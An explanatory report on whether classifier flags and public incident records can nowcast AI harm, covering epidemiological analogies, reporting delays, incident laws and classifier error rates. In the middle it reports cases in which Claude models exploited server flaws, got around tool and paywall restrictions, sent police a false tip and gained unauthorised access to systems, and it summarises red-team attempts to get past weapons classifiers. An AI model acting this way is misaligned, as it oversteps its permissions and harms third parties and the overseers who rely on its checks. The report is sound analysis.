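*y*(*t*) is the logit of the CDC's figure for week *t*. The first sum covers the CDC's figures for the previous 52 weeks, and the second covers 100 search terms, where *X*ᵢ(*t*) is the logarithm of how often people searched for term *i*. Every week, the researchers re-estimated all the coefficients from the latest 104 weeks of data. Because there were more coefficients than weeks, they added a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. On average, only 14 search terms kept nonzero coefficients.

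The table compares each model's errors from March 2009 to July 2015 with those of a baseline that repeats the CDC's figure for the previous week. A value of 0.5 means half the baseline's RMSE, and a value above 1 means the model did worse.

| Model | Whole period | 2009 pandemic | 2010/11 | 2011/12 | 2012/13 | 2013/14 | 2014/15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
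| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 3.02 | 4.45 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Last three CDC figures | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Last three CDC figures and Google Flu Trends | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 1.38 | 1.28 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

ARGO's error was 39% lower than the error from repeating last week's figure, while Google's was more than twice the error from repeating it. ARGO also used a full year of CDC figures, so its advantage over the model with three CDC figures did not come entirely from searches.

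The last two rows show more clearly what Google's estimates contributed. Over the whole period, adding them reduced the error from 0.96 to 0.91. They reduced it in 2010/11 but increased it in 2011/12 and 2012/13, when Google was overestimating flu, even though the researchers re-estimated the combined model on a moving two-year window. (The 2009 results make Google's estimates look better than they were, because Google had fitted its revised model to part of the pandemic.) An indicator can therefore make a nowcast worse even when the model also contains good official data.

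ARGO performed better because it could drop individual search terms instead of relying on a single total. It still underestimated flu when the pandemic began in spring 2009, but corrected itself a week later by giving searches more weight. In 2012/13 it missed the peak by one week, while Google Flu Trends missed it by about four. ARGO could correct itself quickly because the CDC's figures arrived within a week or two.

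The researchers also depended on what Google chose to publish. When Yang and colleagues downloaded data for the same search terms on 25 days in April 2015, the figures varied between downloads. ARGO was still more accurate on average than the other methods, but the team warns that an abrupt change to the search engine could still make ARGO less accurate. Google later discontinued Flu Trends and said it would share the raw data with selected scientific teams.

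### Cough calls in Östergötland

In a much smaller project, Spreco, Jöud and colleagues used calls to a nurse-staffed telephone line to predict COVID-19 admissions in Östergötland, a Swedish county of about 465,000 people (*Nowcasting (Short-Term Forecasting) of COVID-19 Hospitalizations Using Syndromic Healthcare Data, Sweden, 2020*, 2022). They call the results nowcasts, although predictions of admissions 14 days ahead are strictly forecasts.

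Nurses recorded each caller's main complaint from a fixed list of terms. The team chose two of these, cough and fever in adults, because early clinical studies had found that both were common symptoms of COVID-19. They fixed the method and the criteria for success on 20 March 2020. From 22 March they sent daily predictions to the county's healthcare managers, who used them to plan resources.

Each day, the team looked for the lag, between 14 and 21 days, at which calls and admissions had correlated best. They then recalculated the conversion ratio by dividing admissions in a recent 14-day period by calls in the 14-day period that many days earlier. They multiplied the latest calls by this ratio to predict admissions.

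One criterion for success was an average error below 20%. The table shows how the error varied over selected weeks.

| Week in 2020 | Daily admissions per 100,000 people | Error using cough | Error using fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–28 March | 1.8–3.4 | 9–28% | 14–20% |
| 29 March–4 April | 3.4–4.9 | 3–5% | 17–47% |
| 5–11 April | 3.2–4.5 | 4–6% | 39–52% |
| 19–25 April | 2.1–2.6 | 6–9% | 15–21% |
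| 10–16 May | 1.1–1.5 | 8–17% | 9–11% |
| 24–30 May | 0.9–1.1 | 38–47% | 14–18% |

Calls about cough predicted admissions very well around the peak, but calls about fever did not, although clinicians in China had found fever to be more common than cough among COVID-19 patients. Spreco and colleagues suggest that many callers with fever had influenza, which had peaked in the county on 10 March. The error for fever calls fell to around 10% by mid-May, when confirmed influenza had declined, which fits this explanation.

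Cough calls became unreliable once admissions fell below 1.5 per 100,000 people a day, or about seven a day in the county. Chance accounts for part of this, because by the end of June the county had about 20 admissions a week, and a count of that size has a random error of about 22%. Coughs with other causes probably also made up a growing share of the calls, because they did not decline with COVID-19.

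The study did not compare its predictions with those of a model based on past admissions alone, so it shows that the calls were informative but not how much they improved the predictions.

### Virus levels in wastewater

Wastewater measurements depend less on people's behaviour than counts of searches or calls do. Infected people shed the virus into sewers whether or not they see a doctor, and laboratories can measure how much reaches a treatment plant. But the number of hospital admissions that follow a given amount of virus can change.

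In *Association between SARS-CoV-2 in wastewater and COVID-19 hospitalizations*, Mustapha, Choi and colleagues (2025) at the drug company Pfizer compared virus levels in wastewater with hospital admissions in Denmark, the Netherlands and the United States. They divided weekly admissions per million people by the virus level, which they had scaled so that each country's maximum was 1. The median US ratio was 393 while the BA.1 variant was dominant, but 167 under the later JN.1 variant. An analyst who kept using the BA.1 ratio under JN.1 would have estimated more than twice as many admissions as occurred. The correlation between virus levels and admissions nevertheless stayed above 0.9 under every variant.

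The median ratios in Denmark and the Netherlands showed no clear trend, but after adjusting for the virus level, the researchers' regressions found that admissions declined in all three countries. In the US model, the logarithm of admissions fell by about 0.001 a day, so the same virus level corresponded to 31% fewer admissions after a year. Allowing for this decline reduced the model's average error from 27% to 11%, although the researchers estimated the decline from the same period.

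Mustapha and colleagues think that growing immunity, better early treatment or milder variants may explain the change. The measurements also changed, because Denmark cut its sampling sites from 202 to 29 between April 2022 and April 2024. *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany* also found that the relation shifted over time. It lists changes in testing methods and hospital reporting among the possible reasons.

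### Four conditions for a reliable signal

These cases suggest, first, that a signal needs a specific causal link to the outcome. Infection causes coughing, and some people with a cough call a nurse. Flu does not lead people to search for basketball. A signal is also weak if other causes can produce it, as the fever calls showed. Both cases support the OECD's rule that a correlation alone is not enough. If an AI company tested 100 unrelated categories of flags against incident counts at the usual 5% threshold, about five would appear related by chance.

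The lag should also be steady. In Östergötland, the best lag was 14 days on all but three days. However, the team didn't allow lags shorter than 14 days, so the true lag may have been shorter and less stable. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) cites a study of 189 US treatment plants in which virus levels preceded admissions by 2 to 12 days, depending partly on the state and the plant. An error in the lag matters most when admissions change quickly. If admissions double every two weeks, matching them with a signal from one week too early or too late produces an error of about 30% to 40%.

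A third condition is that measurement should not depend on a company's product decisions. The Dutch public health institute uses one laboratory and a standard procedure to analyse sewage from plants serving 99.6% of the population. Van Boven, Hetebrij and colleagues (2023), in *Patterns of SARS-CoV-2 circulation revealed by a nationwide sewage surveillance programme*, still found that single measurements could be about five times too high or too low. This noise was tolerable because virus levels rose and fell 100-fold to 1,000-fold, and because random errors largely cancel out over many samples. A product change, such as a redesigned search page, is more damaging because it can push every count in the same direction and keep it there. An AI company's classifiers and filters are part of its product, so changes to them can bias its signals in the same way.

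Finally, analysts need to correct the signal often against the true outcome. This can partly make up for failures of the other three conditions, and newer models build it in. *EpiFlow* (2026), for example, lets the relation between wastewater and hospital admissions in Virginia vary over time, and reports that wastewater data were useful even when few people were ill or reports were late.

The delay in the record limits how well such correction can work. If the conversion ratio fell at the rate found in the US wastewater data, an analyst who always knew its exact value for the latest period with complete records would still overestimate the current ratio. The estimate would be about 1% too high with a two-week delay and about 13% too high with a four-month delay.

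## The records of AI harm that a nowcast would have to predict

Sweden counted COVID-19 deaths under a single rule, and each day's count was almost complete after 35 days. No authority keeps a comparable count of AI harm in general. An analyst who wanted a series to predict today would probably have to use one of two public collections, both of which depend mainly on the press.

### What the two collections count

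The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a news article or another public document. Editors then decide whether the document describes an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and whether the event is already in the database. In October 2025 the AIID held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them, according to Abraham and colleagues. A nowcast should predict the number of incidents, because the number of reports largely reflects how much journalists wrote about each incident.

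Unlike the AIID, which uses volunteers, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to search news articles for events that involve AI and to group articles that seem to describe the same event. The monitor also lists hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. Automatic collection is fast, but it can find only what the press has published, and a software update could change the count even if the harm stayed the same.

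In both collections, an incident is a less clearly defined unit than a death. One entry may describe a minor collision and another a fraud scheme with hundreds of victims. The self-driving-car incidents in the AIID include a 2017 case about the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and 2021 allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Abraham and colleagues used a language model to sort all incidents into categories, so their counts also depend on how the model classified each case.

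The press and the databases also influence each other. In early 2026 the AIID's blog described fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) as "a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* reported this as the finding of a study. Such coverage may lead other journalists to look for similar frauds, and their articles can then become new database entries.

### From the event to the entry

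The reporting delay for an AI incident has three parts:

reporting delay = time to detection + time to disclosure + time to entry

Detection means somebody notices the event and realises an AI system was involved. Disclosure makes the event public, for example through a lawsuit, a newspaper or a company's own announcement. Finally, an editor or a program enters it in a database.

Anthropic's disclosures show how long detection can take, even inside the company that runs the model. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In some cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. In others, it used link-shortening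 services to get around the limits of its browsing tool, or submitted sensitive forms. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form to say it might have information about a killing. The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

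Most of those 81 days seem to have passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after Claude sent it. If so, Anthropic took at least 62 days to discover the tip and at most 19 more to tell the police. The public learned of the case two days after Anthropic told the police.

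The police had the tip in their records all along, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, but they didn't know that an AI system had sent it. Anthropic probably had some log of the action from the day it happened, but it was useless until somebody examined it. A developer's data therefore provides an early signal only if the developer checks it continuously.

Detection took even longer in a case from January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It disclosed them on 30 July. In August it noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, including one of a fourth incident, from January. It disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September, about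 eight months after it happened. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

Delays like these are hard to correct for. The company found the January incident by looking again in a different place. On 1 August, an analyst who knew of three incidents could not have calculated from earlier delays that a fourth was missing.

### Correcting the delay for self-driving cars

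Abraham and colleagues applied a delay correction to AI incidents using only the public record, with no data from inside AI companies. The correction was one step in an analysis meant to determine which phase a type of incident had reached, such as rare, rapidly expanding, or endemic (stable at a high level).

They began with self-driving cars, for which the AIID had 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, with an average delay of 170 days. They modelled the delays with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. This suits delays that are mostly short but occasionally very long, and it fitted better than the two alternatives they tried. The fitted curve has a mean *μ* of 2.84 and a standard deviation *σ* of 2.59 on the logarithmic scale. Its median is e^2.84, or about 17 days, so a minority of very slow reports accounts for most of the 170-day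 average.

The share of incidents reported within *t* days is:

*F*(*t*) = Φ((ln *t* − *μ*) / *σ*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. For 30 days, ln 30 is 3.40, and (3.40 − 2.84) / 2.59 is 0.22. Φ(0.22) is 0.59, so about 59% of incidents are on record after 30 days. If the database now has 3 incidents from 30 days ago, the estimated eventual total is 3 / 0.59, or about 5.

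| Days since the incident | Share on record | Estimated total if 3 are on record |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 37% | 8.2 |
| 30 | 59% | 5.1 |
| 90 | 74% | 4.1 |
| 180 | 82% | 3.7 |
| 365 | 88% | 3.4 |

The last rows show how slowly incidents enter the record. According to the fitted curve, 18% are still missing after six months. But Abraham and colleagues corrected only the latest six months, because 95% of the delays in their data were no longer than that. The curve therefore implies more long delays than the data contain. If the curve is right, counts for months just before the correction window are too low by nearly a fifth.

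A larger difficulty is that incidents are rare. The AIID contains 0.6 self-driving incidents a month on average, and 57% of months have none. Dividing zero by 0.59 gives zero, so this method gives the same estimate for a month without incidents as for a month whose incidents nobody has reported yet. The Swedish models avoid this problem because they start from an expected level of deaths. In a month that does have incidents, one more article can raise the 30-day estimate by 1.7.

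Small numbers would also make a structural break hard to notice. Sweden recorded enough deaths in two weeks to reveal one, but at 0.6 self-driving incidents a month, it takes about 17 months to collect ten.

### Deepfakes and the one-day delay

There is more data on deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues counted 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025, averaging 13 a month over the last eight months. That rate would give about 160 incidents a year, a count with a random error of about 8%, so an analyst could detect a large change in the conversion ratio within months.

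The delays also look much shorter. Before 2019, incidents often went undiscovered for several years, but after 2021 the median delay was one day and the average was 17 days. About 98% of incidents were reported within four months. Abraham and colleagues corrected only the counts for the latest four months, multiplying the newest month's count by up to five.

The median delay of one day probably understates how long an analyst who relies on the database has to wait. Abraham and colleagues measured the delay from the incident's date to the report's date. Volunteers are unlikely to enter half of all deepfake incidents within a day, so the report's date is probably the day the article appeared. The median would then leave out the time between an article's publication and its entry in the database. This matters because a leading indicator would add little if the full delay were only one day.

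The incident's date may be unreliable too. A fraud can go on for weeks before anyone notices, and if an article does not say when the fraud began, an editor may have to use a date close to publication. The recorded delay is then about zero, however long the victim took to discover the fraud.

Recent incidents also make delays look shorter than they are. Suppose two frauds took place in August 2025, and newspapers reported one the next day and the other a year later. A copy of the database from October 2025 contains only the first, so the only delay an analyst can observe for the August frauds is one day. Statisticians call this right truncation. The reporting triangle corrects for it by estimating each stage of the delay only from events old enough to have reached that stage. A plain median over all recorded incidents does not correct for this bias, which grows when many incidents are recent,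 as they are for deepfakes.

Nobody can check the corrected deepfake series against a fuller count, because none exists. For self-driving cars there is one, in California.

### The comparison with California's collision reports

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. They must also report how many miles their cars drove, and they face penalties for not complying. Because these records don't depend on news coverage, Abraham and colleagues used them to test the AIID.

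They compared monthly counts from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the DMV had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.12. If late reporting had been the main reason for the mismatch, shifting one series against the other should have brought them into line. The team tried every shift up to six months in either direction, and the highest correlation was 0.20, with the AIID two months behind. That is not statistically significant. (Abraham and colleagues give the length of the period as 85 months, although their dates cover 74. With either number, a correlation of 0.20 falls just short of the usual threshold.)

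They also assigned each month to one of six phases, based on the level and recent trend of the counts, first with the AIID and then with the DMV data. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, while chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's *κ* measures agreement beyond chance:

*κ* = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A *κ* of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. This test was somewhat harsh, however, because 54% of months fell into the "no evidenced occurrence" phase with the AIID data and none did with the DMV data. The two could therefore have agreed in at most 46% of months, which limits *κ* to about 0.40.

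The clearest failure concerns Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the DMV record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the average number of self-driving incidents in the AIID was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to press coverage. The rise was small enough to be due to chance, but the AIID still did not show the fall in collisions.

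The correlation may be low for reasons other than newsworthiness. The AIID includes incidents outside California and incidents involving cars with a human driver in charge, neither of which belongs in the DMV record. The AIID also has few incidents, which makes its monthly counts noisy. If it were a random 6% sample of the DMV's collisions, which would give it about as many incidents as it has, and the monthly number of collisions had a standard deviation of six, random sampling would limit the correlation to about 0.4. The actual correlation of 0.12 is well below that, so selection by the press or the difference in what the two records cover probably lowered it further.

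A good internal signal can look worthless if a company tests it against a poor record of harm. A signal that matched California's collisions perfectly in every month would also have had a correlation of 0.12 with the AIID, and an analyst who relied on that test would probably have discarded it.

### Why a delay correction cannot repair the selection

A delay correction leaves out incidents that the press never covers, and this can hide large changes in the harm. Suppose that newspapers cover 2% of minor collisions and all serious ones. If a month has 100 minor collisions and 2 serious ones, the record eventually contains 4 incidents for that month. If the next month has 200 minor collisions and no serious ones, the record again contains 4. A perfect delay correction would give 4 for both months, even though collisions almost doubled and the serious ones disappeared.

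The press's selection of events changes as public attention rises and falls, so an analyst can't rely on the records even to follow the trend for each type of event. When Abraham and colleagues compared deepfake incidents with Google searches for the word "deepfake", they found that a typical increase in searches (one standard deviation) went with 88% more recorded incidents, after allowing for the spread of deepfake software and the trend over time. The estimate could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). If it is roughly right, a burst of public interest could nearly double the count without any change in the number of deepfakes.

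Abraham and colleagues argue that experts who read the AIID's entries can learn things that the counts do not show. The conference version of their paper describes the framework's contribution as "structuring expert judgment, not replacing it". They demonstrated this with self-driving cars. They excluded Tesla's cars, which had human supervision, and looked at where each remaining incident had happened and which company was involved. They identified three events from the entries: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's arrival there in 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. On their reading, the number of miles driven largely determined the risk in California, so these dates marked the main changes in that risk.

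The demonstration is persuasive evidence that reading the entries is useful, but it was not a blind test. The readers already knew the industry's history and had the DMV results to compare with their own. A fairer test would use an unfamiliar type of incident and experts who had not seen the official figures. The method also produces dates and descriptions, whereas a nowcast needs a number for each month. Experts could still improve a nowcast by telling the analyst that a company had left the market, or that a surge in entries all came from one widely reported case.

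### Estimating what no record contains

Statisticians have a method for estimating never-reported cases, called capture-recapture. It comes from ecology, where researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. For AI incidents, the two catches would be two lists. If one list has *n*₁ incidents, the other has *n*₂, and *m* appear on both, the estimated total is:

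*N* = *n*₁ · *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one list has 80 frauds, the other has 50, and 20 are on both. The second list includes 20 of the first list's 80 frauds, or a quarter. If its 50 frauds are also a quarter of all frauds, the total is 200. The two lists together contain 110 different frauds, so about 90 are on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a fraud more likely to be on the other. The AIID and the OECD monitor violate this assumption because both draw on the news. Suppose there are 1,000 frauds, of which 100 are newsworthy, and each list catches 60% of the newsworthy frauds and 2% of the others. Each list then has 78 entries, with about 36 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 167. That estimate covers little more than the newsworthy frauds and leaves out most of the other 900.

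Lists with different origins, such as police reports and insurance claims, would be better, but they can still make the estimate too high. If victims who go to the police are less likely to contact their insurer, the overlap between the lists will be too small. The same happens when an analyst fails to recognise that two entries describe the same fraud, which is an easy mistake to make when police and insurers remove names. With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between them, but they still have to assume something about the people who appear on none.

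### Laws that could create better records

California's collision rule suggests that a usable record needs a fixed definition, a deadline, penalties and a measure of exposure. Lawmakers have since written reporting duties for other kinds of AI, three of which matter most here.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
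| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | In use by the companies that signed it |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |

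Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or for medical devices, to report serious incidents. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty was to apply from August 2026. But an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. A useful series of Article 73 reports is therefore unlikely before 2028.

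The code of practice covers models such as those behind general chatbots, so it comes closest to the harms that a chatbot company's filters might help predict. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code sets out how its signatories should do so. They must send a first report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death and fifteen days of other serious harm. Updates and a final report follow. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, not the public, so outside researchers could use them as the series to predict only if the office released at least the totals.

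SB 53 covers far rarer events. The critical safety incidents it lists include deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from a developer losing control of a model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. In the fourth type, a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Ordinary fraud and most suicides involving chatbots would not qualify. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and must publish anonymised summaries every year from January 2027. If the law works as intended, the number of incidents should be close to zero, so there would be almost no data for fitting a statistical model.

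None of these authorities appears to have published a count of the reports it has received so far.

Even when the counts exist, the deadlines will shorten only part of the delay. All three deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident or discovers it. A 15-day limit would not have shortened the two months or more before Anthropic learned of the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Probably none of the three rules would have required a report, because the tip went to a spam folder and did no serious harm.

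Abraham and colleagues recommend extending Article 73 to all types of incidents, with a common set of categories and deadlines between 24 hours and 15 days depending on severity. They also recommend protecting companies that volunteer information about near misses. A broader duty would produce larger counts, which would give a nowcast a better series to predict. But companies would find the definition harder to apply consistently, because deciding whether there was "any unwanted harm to legal rights", one of the suggested triggers, takes far more judgement than deciding whether two vehicles touched.

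A new reporting duty also causes a structural break. When it takes effect, the share of harms recorded may rise sharply, and a conversion ratio calculated from press reports will then be too low. Analysts could limit the error by continuing the old series alongside the new one for a year or two and comparing them month by month, as Abraham and colleagues did with the AIID and the DMV.

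## What filter triggers, classifier flags and account suspensions measure

The public record of AI harm leaves out whatever journalists do not cover, while a developer's own counts, for rare harms, consist mostly of innocent activity. The analogy with intensive care holds only if the signal measures activity that gives rise to the harm. How well a developer's count does this depends on the stage of its process at which it takes the count.

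### From one message to a police referral

When a ChatGPT user writes that he wants to hurt a former colleague, automatic systems examine the message first. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Its classifiers work in real time, according to a child-safety document from OpenAI (2025). Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a similar system, in which several classifiers can run at once. Each is a version of Claude that checks for one type of violation, so one message could produce several flags.

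OpenAI notes that some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several conversations. A flag may therefore come well after the first worrying message, and the company has to choose whether to count messages, conversations or accounts.

Trained staff then review the flag and may confirm a violation, refer it for closer examination or dismiss it. In its child-safety work, OpenAI uses expert review only when a classifier has flagged possible abuse. Reviewers who work this way can remove false flags but cannot find cases the classifiers missed.

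A confirmed violation can lead to a warning or a ban. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the severity of the violation and the user's earlier violations among the factors in that decision, so the same message may get one user banned and another only warned. According to OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024, an automatic system keeps each account's history and sends the warnings, but the violations that lead to a ban typically come from manual review.

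OpenAI investigates the very few cases that suggest serious real-world harm in more depth, using structured criteria, and notifies the police if the risk to other people is imminent and credible. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI did not automatically refer cases of suicide risk to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A count of police referrals would therefore be almost useless for estimating suicides.

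The table sets out the stages. The timing is partly an inference from the order of the steps.

| Stage | What the company can count | Who decides | When the count is ready | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic detection | Flags and blocked answers | Classifiers and other programs | The same day | Thresholds, and the types of harm covered |
| Human review | Confirmed violations | Trained staff | When staff reach the case | The number of reviewers |
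| Warning | Warnings sent | An automatic system | Soon after a recorded violation | The company's rules on repeat violations |
| Ban | Closed accounts | Mostly staff | After review; an appeal may reverse it | Policy, and users who open new accounts |
| Police referral | Cases referred | Staff, with expert advice in difficult cases | After an in-depth investigation | The requirement of imminent, credible risk to others |

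Published totals do not always reflect these distinctions. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counted warnings under "suspension" and counted each action separately when one piece of content led to several. The total is therefore higher than the number of accounts closed.

### Why most flags for a rare harm are false

The number of flags depends on four quantities:

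flags = *E* · [*π* · *s* + (1 − *π*) · *f*]

*E* is exposure, here the number of users in a week. *π* is the true prevalence, the share of users doing what the classifier is meant to detect. The sensitivity *s* is the share of these users the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate *f* is the share of other users it flags.

Suppose a chatbot has 800 million weekly users, and one in a million of them is planning a serious crime with its help. If *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.001, the classifier catches 90% of the 800 planners and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. It produces 720 true flags and about 800,000 false ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

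If the number of planners doubles to 1,600, the classifier produces another 720 true flags, which raises the total by about 0.09%. Nobody could detect that rise, because the number of false flags would vary by about 900 from week to week by chance alone, even if users' behaviour were otherwise steady. A 1% increase in users would add about 8,000 flags, 11 times as many as the doubling of planners.

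The result is less bleak for more common activities. The next table keeps the same *s* and *f* and changes only the prevalence.

| Share of users doing it | True flags per million users | False flags per million users | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
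| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

The last column shows precision, which is also almost exactly the percentage by which the total number of flags rises when the true cases double. At a precision of 47%, twice as many true cases mean about 47% more flags. Raw flags might be a usable signal for something as common as attempts to write spam, but not for something as rare as planned attacks.

### What review adds, and where it stops

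Human review works as a second test. Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of the true cases in the example and mistakenly confirm one in 1,000 of the false flags. They confirm 684 true cases and about 800 false ones, so precision rises from 0.09% to 46%. If the true cases doubled, the number of confirmed flags would rise by 46%, enough for an analyst to notice.

People would have to read 800,000 flagged cases every week. OpenAI described the reviewers who handle threats to others as "a small team" in a post that Al-Sibai quoted in the online magazine Futurism. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

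Suppose the team can review only 50,000 flags a week, about one in 16, and picks them at random. It confirms about 93 cases. If the numbers of users and planners both double, the classifier produces twice as many flags, but the team still reviews 50,000 and confirms about 93, so the number of confirmed cases stays the same even though there are twice as many planners. An analyst can correct for this by multiplying the total number of flags by the share of reviewed flags that the team confirmed, but only if the company releases both numbers and the team chose flags at random.

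A sensible team would start with the most alarming flags. It would then find more genuine cases, but its capacity would limit the count. If a team can handle 500 cases a week and nearly all of them are already genuine, it will confirm about 500 however many more there are. If the team works through a backlog instead, it will eventually review every flag, but the count would be delayed, and delayed most when flags are surging. That would break the requirement of a steady interval between signal and record.

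Investigators' priorities also affect the count. OpenAI's EU report for 2024 describes investigators who search particular services for particular kinds of abuse, such as attempted fraud. A company that assigns more investigators to fraud will probably ban more fraudsters, whether or not fraud has increased.

Users can report harmful conversations that no classifier flagged. In September 2025, researchers used an account registered to a 13-year-old to send OpenAI 20 reports of harmful answers. Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* says that one received a reply within two weeks. OpenAI may have examined the others without replying, so the test is a better measure of whether the company replies to users than of whether it detects harm.

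### Error rates of deployed classifiers

The false-positive rate in the example was invented. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives the most detailed recent figures for a real system. The classifiers detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the researchers ran their newest system on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment (alongside the live service).

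The system has two stages. The first is a classifier that uses very little compute and monitors every exchange through the model's internal activity. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that uses more compute, and the combined score would have blocked 0.05% of traffic. The system therefore yields two possible "flag counts", one about 110 times as large as the other. A company that published either count without saying which it was would badly mislead an analyst.

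The 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged, rightly or wrongly, so the false-positive rate *f* was at most about 0.05% per query. That is half the rate in the illustration, but the illustration counted users. At 0.05% per query, someone who sends 20 queries a week would have about a 1% chance of at least one false flag in a given week if errors were independent, which they probably aren't. Cunningham and colleagues found that the low-compute classifier flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so false flags may be concentrated among chemists and biologists.

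Developers also partly choose the false-positive rate, because a classifier gives each exchange a score and the developer decides how high the score must be to count as a flag. For several of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set this threshold so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. When a developer sets the starting level of a count this way, only later changes in the count could contain information about users.

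Earlier figures show how much the rate depends on the version and the test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the method, found that an earlier system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. That increase amounts to only 19 conversations, so the random error is more than a fifth of the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of queries.

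Sensitivity is much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many harmful requests a classifier has missed. In the illustration, 80 planners go unflagged among 800 million users, so a researcher checking unflagged users at random would have to read the conversations of about 10 million people to find one planner.

Developers therefore measure how well their classifiers withstand deliberate attacks. Cunningham and colleagues had people spend an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get past the newest system. Only one method obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. In a separate test on about 7,000 stored attack attempts, roughly 1.4% succeeded against the best version of the low-compute classifier. These results concern skilled attackers and weapons of mass destruction, so they don't show how often the classifiers would detect ordinary fraud,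 or a distressed teenager who isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Safeguards can also fail that teenager after detection. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to their child's if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that the safeguards had not notified parents. A count of parental notifications would omit such failures, which are among the most important cases.

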